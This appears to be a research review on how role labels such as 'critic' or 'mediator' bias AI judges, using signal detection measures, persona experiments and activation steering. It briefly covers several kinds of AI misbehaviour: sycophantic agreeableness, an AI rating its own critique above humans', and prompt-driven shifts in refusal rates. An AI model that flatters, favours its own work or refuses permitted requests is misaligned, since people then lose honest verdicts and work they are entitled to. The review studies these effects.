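# Role stereotypes in AI reviewers, critics and arbiters

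## Reviewers, critics and arbiters, and how to measure a bias in their verdicts

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are often used to judge work as well as produce it. They grade other models' answers, review computer code and scientific papers, and pick winners in debates. The prompt for such a job usually begins by assigning the model a role, and that role may bias the verdict.

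Suppose a researcher sends one short paper to the same model three times. Told "you are a reviewer", the model scores the paper 6 out of 10 and recommends acceptance. Told "you are a critic", it lists five weaknesses and recommends rejection. Told "you are a mediator" and that two earlier readers disagreed, it proposes acceptance after major revision. The paper stayed the same, so leaving aside random variation between runs, something in the prompts changed the recommendation. But the words "critic" and "mediator" may not be the cause. The critic's prompt may also have asked for a list of weaknesses, and the mediator's prompt mentioned a disagreement that the reviewer's prompt did not.

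A real system, TRUST, comes close to this. It gives each political statement to a critical, a balanced and a charitable "advocate" and then combines their scores. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) used another model to classify the stance of the advocates' written reasoning. It classified only 15 of the charitable advocate's 150 texts as charitable. Dietrich then told that advocate to look for the valid core of a statement even when this went against the fact-check. It now kept to its role in all 44 runs where it had rated the statement's facts positively, in 18 of 35 where it had rated them neutral, and in none of the 71 where it had rated them as selectively distorted. The advocate's view of the facts mostly overrode its role, which is encouraging. But the three advocates ran on three different models, and the original prompt told the charitable one that fact-checks take priority over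 its role, so we can't tell how much effect the word "charitable" had.

### What the roles are

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the general practice as using a language model to evaluate objects, actions or decisions by predefined rules, criteria or preferences. They write it as

$$E \leftarrow P(x \oplus C)$$

where x is the work, C is the context (the prompt template and any earlier conversation), and the model P turns the two together into an evaluation E. The role sits in C. A role effect is a change in the verdict E that comes from changing the role while the work and the evidence about it stay as they were.

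In this report, a reviewer assesses one piece of work and gives a score or a recommendation. Most automatic grading of model answers is reviewing in this sense, and so is an AI report on a conference submission. The survey *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) found such systems useful for a first pass and least reliable at judging novelty or scrutinising methods.

A critic has the narrower job of finding faults, such as bugs in a proposed change to a program. An arbiter settles a disagreement between two or more positions. Debate judges, moderators and mediators are all arbiters, but their aims differ. A debate judge should work out who is right. A mediator can succeed by getting people to agree, so *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI mediators in negotiations with several parties, compares levels of consensus. Compromise is often sensible in a pay dispute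 but is a bad way to decide whether a proof is correct.

Researchers use these names loosely. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, simulated a conference in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played six types of reviewer and the area chair, who makes the final decision. The reviewers include a "Critic", who applies strict standards and often defaults to scepticism, and a "Harmonizer", who looks for consensus and avoids extreme judgements. The designers wrote these stereotypes into the personas, so a harsh Critic in this simulation is little evidence of how a model would behave if it were only called a critic.

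### Four possible sources of a difference

The role label is a bare statement such as "you are a critic", with no further instructions. If the label alone changes the verdict, a plausible cause is a role-stereotype prior, an expectation about how critics behave that the model picked up in training. This prior shifts the verdict before the model weighs the evidence.

Some results point to persona effects without isolating the effect of a role stereotype. In *PeerCheck* (2026), three models reviewed papers as professors, PhD students, undergraduates and industry experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the maximum rating of 8 in 57.7% of cases as a PhD student and 53.5% as a professor. GPT-4o was more generous as an industry expert, at 51.3%, while DeepSeek-V3 never went above 20.5% under any persona. We would expect more agreement if all three had absorbed the same stereotype of the generous professor.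 Personas can also change tone. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts for 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found that the roles mostly made answers sound more expert and structured, and less readable, without broadly making them better. A persona could likewise make a critic's report sound harsher without changing its verdict.

Task demand is what the prompt asks for. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave judges a "Strict" persona that starts with "You are a highly critical academic reviewer" and ends with "If uncertain, lower the score." A model that marks down doubtful work under this prompt is following instructions, so its strictness isn't evidence of a stereotype. The same goes for the strict prompt in *Beyond Rating* (2026), which calls the model a tough academic reviewer and tells it not to fear giving low scores. The prompts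 in *TinyScientist* (2025), a toolkit for building research agents, allow a better comparison. Two versions cast the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue, but one tells it to reject when unsure and the other to accept when unsure. Because the role is the same, any gap between their verdicts comes from the instructions.

The output format can also implicitly require criticism. A reviewer told to list five weaknesses will tend to list five, regardless of the paper's quality. The reviewer prompt in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) avoids this by setting a maximum of five criticisms and explicitly allowing none.

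A model's verdict may also depend on its place in the workflow, meaning what it gets to see and what happens to the verdict. The Critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) has no access to the source documents behind the draft it assesses. It scores the draft from 0 to 100, and anything under a threshold, typically 85, goes back to the model that wrote it. If someone renamed this Critic "Reviewer" and also gave it the sources, either change could explain a milder verdict. Whose work the model is judging matters too. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI rated its own critique 8 and found no failures in it, after flagging at least one failure in each of four human reviewers' critiques. This is one case, and the AI's critique may have been the best of the five, but self-preference would produce the same pattern.

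Finally, models have biases that don't depend on their role. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change which one is better, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that it reversed 32% of verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 12 to 15% from the stronger MiniMax models. Judges can also be too agreeable. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checking feedback on 366 faulty high-school programs accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. Updating a model can also change its verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) traces how verdicts on the same papers shifted between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. If an experiment uses one model as the critic and another as the reviewer, its results will include all of these differences, which may be mistaken for effects of the role.

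### Why accuracy alone cannot show a role effect

Comparing a model's accuracy under two roles, on work of known quality, doesn't isolate a bias in its verdicts, because accuracy combines two kinds of failure. A judge may be unable to tell flawed work from sound work, or it may tell them apart quite well but reject too often or too rarely.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reach nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a benchmark that tests when a model should call a software tool. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't. The two models need opposite corrections, and you can't tell this from their accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2024) similarly found that plain percentage agreement with humans barely distinguished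 good AI judges from poor ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception under uncertainty, separates the two failings. In this theory, each piece of work produces some amount of evidence that it is flawed. Flawed work produces more on average than sound work, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. The judge rejects everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

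Both can be worked out from two shares. Let H be the share of flawed work that the judge rejects, and F the share of sound work that it rejects, which is its rate of false alarms. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives the point, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. Likewise 80% of it lies below +0.84 and 20% below −0.84. A larger d' means a more discerning judge, and a more negative c means one that rejects more readily. (A share of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so researchers commonly add half a rejection to each count and one item to each total.)

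In an invented example, judges review 100 flawed and 100 sound items. A neutral judge rejects 80 of the flawed items and 20 of the sound ones. Its d' is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and its c is 0. A harsh judge rejects 93 flawed items and 42 sound ones. Since z(0.93) is about 1.48 and z(0.42) is about −0.20, its d' is also about 1.68, but its c is about −0.64. The harsh judge is stricter than the neutral one but no better at telling flawed items from sound ones. The table adds a lenient judge, the mirror image of the harsh one.

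| Judge | H | F | Accuracy when half the work is flawed | d' | c | Share of rejections that are right when 10% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 | 31% |
| Harsh | 0.93 | 0.42 | 75.5% | 1.68 | −0.64 | 20% |
| Lenient | 0.58 | 0.07 | 75.5% | 1.68 | +0.64 | 48% |

Measured by accuracy, the harsh judge looks slightly less skilled than the neutral judge and exactly as skilled as the lenient one. Neither comparison helps detect a role effect.

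The last column shows the effect of strictness when flaws are rare. Out of 1,000 items, 100 of them flawed, the neutral judge rejects 80 flawed and 180 sound ones, so about 31% of its rejections are right. The harsh judge rejects 93 flawed and 378 sound ones, so only about 20% of its rejections are right. It catches 13 more flawed items than the neutral judge but also rejects 198 more sound ones. Accuracy is even more misleading here, since a judge that accepted everything would score 90% without being able to tell good work from bad.

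Strictness is not a fault in itself. If a missed flaw could bring down a power station, the harsh judge may well be the right choice. The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how serious each kind of error is. With 10% of the work flawed and both errors equally bad, a judge with a d' of 1.68 makes the fewest mistakes at a c of about +1.3 (the natural logarithm of 9, the odds against a flaw, divided by d'). That is more lenient than any judge in the table. A role effect on c is worrying because a bare label carries no information about the work or the consequences of mistakes, so it should not affect the threshold.

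The same formulas also describe habits that judges have before anyone assigns them a role. The agreeable judges in *Beyond Consensus*, for example, have H below 0.25 and F below 0.04, which puts their c above roughly +1.2. When judges give marks instead of accepting or rejecting, other statistical models serve a similar purpose. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) took 17 language models' ratings of 1,600 news summaries and estimated each rater's severity separately from the quality of the summaries.

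### How well the framework fits language models

The theory is useful only if things that ought to shift a judge's threshold move the criterion, c, and leave sensitivity, d', roughly unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this by asking open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Some prompts stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average over 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". Sensitivity changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction. In many comparisons the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so the criterion had little room to move. In the 14 where it was free to move, it shifted reliably every time, while d' did so in three. Swapping the order of the two possible answers also mainly affected the criterion,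 which moved by 0.78, compared with 0.16 for d'.

The models were often close to chance on this task, so it doesn't show them at their best as judges, but it does show how much a single sentence can shift their verdicts. A stated share is a good reason to move a threshold, and Laubrock calculated how far an ideal observer would move it. The base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, moved 6 to 51% of that distance. After that training, five of the six overshot it, by factors of 1.3 to 3.9. If a role works as an unspoken hint about how common flaws are, assistants might overreact to that too.

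*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on prompts. The study tested 13 models under eight families of system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request), counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. The prompt family had a much larger effect on the criterion (how readily a model refuses) than on sensitivity (how well it tells unsafe requests from safe ones). Partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was .286 for the criterion and .080 for sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily, without reliably improving sensitivity.

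Two things limit what we can conclude about roles from this. Some of the clearer prompts told the model to refuse when unsure, which is a task demand. And the three proprietary frontier models answered only 28 to 30 requests each in this analysis, compared with 850 for the open ones. The differences between models (.914 for sensitivity and .942 for the criterion) were also far larger than the prompts' effects, which is a good reason to compare roles on the same model.

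Dong and colleagues tested models with FlipAct, a diagnostic in which a model judges whether using a tool would improve a physical situation, for example whether running a humidifier would help in a very dry room. A fixed rule determines each correct answer. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks its yes and no answers, pushed the model along it, and then trained four models to imitate their own pushed copies. The criterion moved towards acting, and sensitivity did not change significantly. They had chosen push strengths that kept sensitivity close to its old value, so that result alone is weaker evidence than it seems. But the shift carried over to six other benchmarks, and on the five where they could check, the models' ability to rank the cases changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

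FlipAct also found two problems that could mislead anyone measuring role bias. In four of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No", which FlipAct detected by reversing the question so that "No" meant acting. A critic that answers "No" to "Is this paper sound?" could have the same preference. A model's criterion on FlipAct also barely predicted its criterion on three of four other benchmarks, so harshness may depend on the task rather than being a general trait of the model.

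The main evidence that sensitivity and criterion don't move separately comes from Cacioli (2026), *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a preregistered study of three small models answering factual questions over 168,000 trials. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved sensitivity and criterion together. Prompts that told two of the models to be cautious moved the criterion by at most 0.11, with no graded shifts, lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25, and made the models refuse about a tenth of the questions. The prompt test was exploratory and used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so Gupta and Tanwisuth's much broader study should probably count for more. Still, a prompt meant to make a judge stricter can also make it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

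Cacioli also found that the two bell curves had unequal widths in every condition, whereas the simple formulas assume equal widths. This mismatch can distort d'. For example, the neutral judge's evidence about flawed work might be more spread out than its evidence about sound work, to about the degree that Cacioli measured in the assistant models (a ratio of 0.6). If this judge became harsher only by lowering its threshold, until it rejected 42% of sound work, it would reject about 89% of flawed work. The formula would then give a d' of 1.43, down from 1.68, even though the judge's ability to tell the two apart had not changed. So when a harsh role comes with a large move in c and a small drop in d', the drop is weak evidence that the role made the judge less discerning.

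## Why a role can change a model's judgement

If a model becomes harsher when a prompt calls it a critic, there are at least five possible reasons. It may be imitating the critics in its training text, or exaggerating them. The prompt may imply that the work has faults. The role may change an internal setting that controls how readily the model rejects things. Or the training that turned the model into an assistant may have rewarded agreeable or critical-sounding answers. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the others could work by changing the internal setting. But they lead to different predictions, and some have much more evidence than others.

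### Imitation

A role-stereotype prior could come from imitation. Language models first learn to predict text, including reviews, debates and negotiations, so the label "you are a critic" may lead a model to predict what a typical critic would say about the work. The model's verdict should then shift toward what people expect from that role.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped how models represent characters like these. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, and a second model filtered out the answers that didn't express the role. The researchers then averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) over the remaining answers to get a "role vector", which works like a set of coordinates for the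 role.

Lu and colleagues next looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. The main one was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' default assistant persona is almost at the reviewers' end. They compute the Assistant Axis, a closely related direction, by subtracting the average activation for fully played roles from the average default activation.

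So "reviewer" is close to these models' default persona. It was among the five most similar roles in Llama, and "moderator" was among the five in Qwen. The models also tend to keep their own identity when given a professional role. Qwen, told to act as a debugger, still gave its name as Qwen. It called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, only when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end. If the imitation account is right, "you are a reviewer" should therefore change rather little, and labels further from the default should change more.

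But we can't infer how a role would judge from its place on this axis. Angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. Two roles could likewise be close together on the axis and differ in strictness. Lu and colleagues also asked the models questions like "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" and didn't ask them to judge work of known quality.

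Some evidence supports the idea that models learn roles before assistant training. In Gemma, the role vectors from the base model and the assistant model were almost identical. This match is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model was reading answers that the assistant model had written, so some of the similarity must come from the shared text.

A clear representation of a role may also have little influence on the output. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, extracted vectors for six occupational roles from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors were stable, and distinct enough to separate a mergers lawyer from a professor of corporate law. Adding a vector to the activations, without any role prompt, raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role by up to 22.8 percentage points in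 Qwen, but by at most 7.0 points in Llama, whose vectors had passed the same tests. Telling the model its role worked at least as well as adding the vector in both models.

Some experiments show that an assigned identity can change a model's answers. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models act as jurors in American criminal cases. Across 432,000 decisions, they were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was the opposite of their assigned one and more lenient towards those who shared it. Imitation explains this well, but reproducing human biases is arguably what a model should do when asked to simulate a human juror. The result in *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) is harder to excuse. Models of the ChatGPT-3.5 generation scored 33% lower on average on reasoning problems when given the persona of a physically disabled person than when given that of an able-bodied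 one, although the persona had no bearing on the problems.

Both of these experiments varied who the model was supposed to be, while "critic" and "mediator" are jobs. The claim that a job title alone changes an AI judge's verdict through imitation is still a conjecture.

### Exaggeration

A model might also overdo the role. Real critics sometimes like what they read, and a caricature of a critic would not.

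*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a way to measure caricature in simulations of people. It defines a caricature as a simulation that makes the person recognisable (individuation) by overstating the traits that define them (exaggeration). In the study, GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, such as "a conservative" or "a nonbinary person", with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic.

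For individuation, they trained a classifier to tell a persona's comments from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. If it did no better than chance, there was no caricature. For exaggeration, they needed two reference points, namely what the unspecified person writes about the topic and what the persona writes when the prompt names no topic at all. The words that distinguish these two sets of texts define an axis running from the topic to the persona. Cheng and colleagues then measured how closely each set of texts points along this axis and computed

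$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{pt} - s_t}{s_p - s_t}$$

where $s_{pt}$ is the average similarity to the axis when the persona writes about the topic, $s_t$ is the figure for the unspecified person on that topic, and $s_p$ is the figure for the persona without a topic. A score of 0 means that the persona writes like anyone else would. A score of 1 means that it writes as though nobody had given it a topic. With invented values of −0.1 for $s_t$, 0.3 for $s_p$ and 0.2 for $s_{pt}$, the score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

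The classifier could pick out every persona. Exaggeration was highest for political, nonbinary and several non-white personas. When asked about computers and electronics, GPT-4's nonbinary commenter wrote mostly about identity. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, and the caricature declined as the researchers made the health topic more specific. If the same is true of critics, a model should exaggerate its role more when it has little material to review, such as an abstract, than when it has a full proof to check.

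You could apply the same formula to a critic by comparing its report on a paper with one written without a role, and with what the model writes when told it's a critic but given no paper. However, CoMPosT didn't include occupations, and it measures wording, which can change while the verdict stays the same. It also misses some stereotypes, such as when GPT-4's "woman" persona had a low caricature score despite expressing delight with a new vacuum cleaner. A follow-up, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), puts caricatured personas into simulated social networks and links polarisation to how researchers build the personas, but these personas are political.

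The closest evidence on reviewing is in *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), which compared human reviews with those Gemma wrote under a plain prompt and an expert-reviewer prompt. On a score for depth of argument, humans averaged 1.58, while Gemma averaged 1.77 with the plain prompt and 2.96 with the expert prompt. In a sense, the expert prompt exaggerated Gemma's own style, moving its reviews further from human ones. But deeper arguments needn't mean harsher verdicts, so I still consider it a conjecture that a role exaggerates verdicts.

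### Presupposition

The task demand "List the weaknesses of this paper" implies that the paper has some. A model may treat this as information, much as Laubrock's models did when they were told what share of the texts was AI-written. If so, a "reviewer" and a "critic" will be equally harsh when both are asked for weaknesses, and telling the model that there may be nothing wrong will remove much of the extra harshness.

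*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It compares two prompts for checking solutions to maths problems step by step, a basic one and an optimised one that tells the model to be more critical. With the small Qwen3-1.7B, the critical prompt cut the share of sound solutions that the model accepted by 20 to 29 percentage points, depending on the problem set, and increased the share of errors it located by only 2 to 6 points. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the critical prompt increased the share of errors located by 4 to 8 points, and acceptance of sound solutions changed by only about 2 points in either direction. But Qwen3-8B could barely check the competition problems in Hard2Verify, even when it reasoned at length before answering. In that test, the critical prompt cut its acceptance of sound solutions from 94.0% to 78.6%.

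I think the instruction matters most when the model can't determine whether the work is right, because it then has little else to base a verdict on. An explicit demand to be critical is stronger than a presupposition, and the optimised prompts may have differed from the basic one in other ways. Still, this mechanism needs fewer assumptions than imitation or exaggeration, since it requires only that models act on their instructions.

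### An internal strictness setting

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside the model when it accepts or rejects a step. They noticed that when Qwen3-8B got a verdict wrong, its reasoning often looked like an excuse for a decision it had already made. The model restated faulty calculations without redoing them, or treated a quibble about wording as an error. It checks each step of the solution in a separate paragraph, with a blank line between paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues guessed that the leaning towards "correct" or "incorrect" was already present in the model's activations at the blank line before each paragraph.

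To find it, they took 500 flawed solutions from a training set called ActPRM and had the model check each one 16 times, with some randomness. They kept only the solutions that the model had passed as fully correct at least once and had also faulted at exactly the right step at least once. This gave them right and wrong verdicts on the same work. For each check, they recorded the activations at the blank line just before the paragraph on the faulty step, and then subtracted one average from the other:

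$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{rejected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{accepted}}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{rejected}}$ is the average over the checks that caught the error, and $\bar{h}_{\text{accepted}}$ is the average over those that missed it. The difference is a steering vector, a direction in which to push the model to make it stricter. They built a lenient vector the same way from 500 sound solutions, subtracting the average before wrongful rejections from the average before correct acceptances.

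They then had Qwen3-8B check new solutions, from the maths portion of ProcessBench, a benchmark in which human annotators have marked the first error in each solution. At every blank line they added the vector to the activations $h$ and rescaled the result to its original length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h + \alpha d}{\lVert h + \alpha d \rVert}$$

The number α sets the steering strength. The researchers tried five strengths at every fourth layer of the model, which has 36 layers (successive stages of computation). The effect grew smoothly with strength and was concentrated near layer 22. At the best setting, the strict vector reduced under-critical mistakes, in which the model passes a flawed solution as fully correct, by 33.3%. The lenient vector reduced over-critical mistakes, in which the model faults a sound solution, by 56.5%.

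Steering changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. In one problem about bandages, the model had first accepted that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 equals x + 44. Under the strict vector, it worked out that −16 + 100 is 84 and corrected the total to x + 59. The model could therefore do the sum all along, but its leaning towards acceptance had apparently kept it from doing so. A lenient role could plausibly have the same effect, making the model miss errors it is capable of finding.

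Applying the strict vector to every solution made the model catch more errors but also reject more sound work, as we would expect from a change in the criterion. Zhou and colleagues avoided this with VerifySteer, which first uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's activations whether a solution is correct. The two-way version then pushes the model towards strictness if the solution looks wrong and towards leniency if it looks right. On Hard2Verify, this helped FARE-20B, a model specially trained for checking, locate 37.3% of errors instead of 28.5% and accept 81.0% of sound solutions instead of 76.2%. Both kinds of mistake became rarer, so VerifySteer did more than shift the criterion. Some of the gain must come from the labelled examples used to train the classifier.

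Other work suggests that something similar exists beyond maths. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced which internal connections five open-weight models use for five kinds of judgement, including grammar and the quality of chatbot answers. The tasks shared a core in the middle-to-late layers, and separate parts near the end turned its output into a rating or a yes-or-no answer. This split can produce contradictions. Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. If a role acts on the shared core, its effect should appear in every answer format, so an effect that appears in ratings but not in yes-or-no answers more likely comes from the final stage.

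There is therefore good evidence for an adjustable strictness setting, at least in open models of moderate size. Neither group tested role labels, so there is no evidence yet that a role adjusts it. A simple test would be to give Qwen3-8B the same solutions with and without the words "you are a critic" and see whether its activations at the blank lines move along the strict vector.

### Training that rewards a tone

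Much of an assistant's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) notes that researchers often attribute sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, to this training. If raters like encouraging feedback, a model may learn to be kind as a reviewer, and if long lists of objections impress them, it may learn to always raise objections as a critic. If this explanation is right, role effects should be weak in base models and grow as models are trained on human feedback.

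Lu and colleagues found a hint that agreeableness predates assistant training. When they pushed base models, which have had no such training, towards the assistant end of their axis, the models increasingly described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Reinforcement learning may partly be selecting a helpful character that already existed, which would make this mechanism hard to separate from imitation. Laubrock's comparison of models before and after assistant training is more informative. It shows that training can make a model too responsive to hints in a prompt, but not that rewards for a particular tone were responsible. The idea that rewards taught models to sound critical in a critic's role is the most speculative of the five.

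### What happens to people who are assigned a side

The effect of a role on people's judgement is well established because psychologists have tested it by assigning roles at random. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) gave students a case about Hans, an employee accused of stealing from his company's safe, with six pieces of evidence for his guilt and six against. Each student took the role of an intern for either the prosecution or the defence and spent 20 minutes outlining a pleading. The students then had to predict how a real court had ruled. (Four German judges had considered the file, and three of them would have convicted.) In the first two experiments, the students' role had ended before they made this prediction, and in all three they had a reason to be accurate.

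| People | Reason to be accurate | Prosecution interns who predicted a conviction | Defence interns who predicted a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | €5 for a correct prediction | 64% | 50% |
| 92 | €100 for a correct prediction, paid in one case out of ten | 56% | 40% |
| 29 | Bias would hurt their own side in a plea bargain | 46% | 37% |

Each of these gaps is statistically weak on its own. The first just passes a one-sided test (p = .039), the second narrowly fails (p = .07), and the third comes from a very small experiment. But *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) found a much larger gap among 391 law students who argued a mock Supreme Court case. More than 50% of those randomly assigned to the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than 20% of those assigned to the respondent. Most of the students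 had held their role for at most about 40 minutes. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

A role can also bias experienced professionals. Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same four offenders, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the study used deception because lawyers in real cases pick experts who already favour their side. The supposed prosecution experts tended to give higher risk scores than the supposed defence experts, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, even though everyone used the same standard instruments. The association's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert was biased.

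Engel and Glöckner also measured how the bias arose. Before the students saw the case, they rated how convincing the same kinds of evidence were in everyday stories, for example a bystander who was 95% sure who had brought a colleague flowers. They rated the evidence again at the end. On a scale from −500 to 500, the prosecution interns in the first experiment marked down the evidence for Hans's innocence by 125 points on average, and the defence interns marked down the evidence for his guilt by 55. Neither group much changed its view of the evidence that helped its own side. Once the researchers accounted for these shifts, the role had no significant effect of its own. So the students' bias came from discounting evidence that didn't fit their side, rather than from demanding more or less proof overall.

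The evidence that AI judges do the same is weak. Cho and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 summarise 200 Swiss court rulings in different legal roles, and another model scored each summary's bias from 0 to 10 by looking for omissions. The judge's summaries averaged 6.5, the prosecutor's 6.6, and those of the defence and private lawyers about 7.0. Cho and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. But they instructed the lawyers to present the arguments that support their client, and the prosecutor to consider evidence on both sides. If o1 had been acting out a stereotype of a prosecutor, its summaries should have been as partisan as the defence's. They scored close to the judge's, which suggests to me that o1 was following its instructions more than acting out the title.

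Language models may also lack the motives that distort human judgement. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models without personas, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. A model could still discount evidence without any such motive, for instance if it writes a one-sided critique and then bases its verdict on that critique.

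## Strict and lenient personas in controlled tests of AI judges

The simplest way to test a persona's effect is to give a model the same work several times and change only the persona in the prompt. *SLMJury*, whose "Strict" persona tells judges to lower the score when uncertain, did this on a large scale and found that the persona barely affected the best judges. Other experiments, mostly on work with no single right answer, found much larger effects.

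### Judges that hold the answer key

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge decided whether answers to questions from eight benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning were correct. The answers came from a stronger model and a weaker one, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was also one of the judges. A program checked each verdict by comparing the answer with the official one. Judges either gave a one-word verdict or reasoned at length first. Each setting covered 64,824 verdicts.

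Five of the judges repeated the whole task under six personas: the strict academic reviewer, an industry professional, a logic checker, a safety auditor, a judge of helpfulness, and a lenient teacher who gives partial credit and forgives minor errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Gap between best and worst of six personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
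| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | One word | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Reasoned | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | One word | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 1.06 |
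| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 | 11.74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | One word | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 10.49 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 | 6.15 |

In the paper's main result, personas changed the accuracy of the top judges, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, by at most 0.55 points when the models gave one-word verdicts. These personas included explicit orders to penalise or forgive. Since those orders hardly affected accuracy, the words "you are a critic" alone probably wouldn't either.

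But the result doesn't extend to weaker judges. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 10.2 points with the Lenient persona, and Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 with the Strict one when it reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a persona more text to influence. Consistent with this, the gaps widened with reasoning for three of the five judges, but they narrowed for the other two.

The gap also excludes the condition with no persona. Compared with that condition, all six personas raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts by 0.8 to 2.2 points. The strict reviewer and the lenient teacher both helped, so the improvement probably came from having any system prompt rather than from the role.

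The judges also had an unusually easy job, because their prompt contained the official answer and told them to look only at the student's final answer. When the two match, even a strict reviewer has little reason to object. Even so, the best judges agreed with the program on only about 79.5% of answers to HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense that HellaSwag requires, but a judge who has the official answer needs very little of it. Some of the disagreements may instead come from the program misreading students' answers, and those errors would be the same under every persona.

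### How a stable accuracy can hide a stricter judge

Accuracy can hide a change in strictness, so we would also need the misses and false alarms under each persona. Laddha and colleagues describe these only in words. LLaMA-3.1-8B began accepting wrong answers that had plausible reasoning under the Lenient persona, and Phi-4-mini began rejecting correct answers under the Strict persona. For the top judges, they break down the errors only for the test without a persona, where 60 to 65% were misses.

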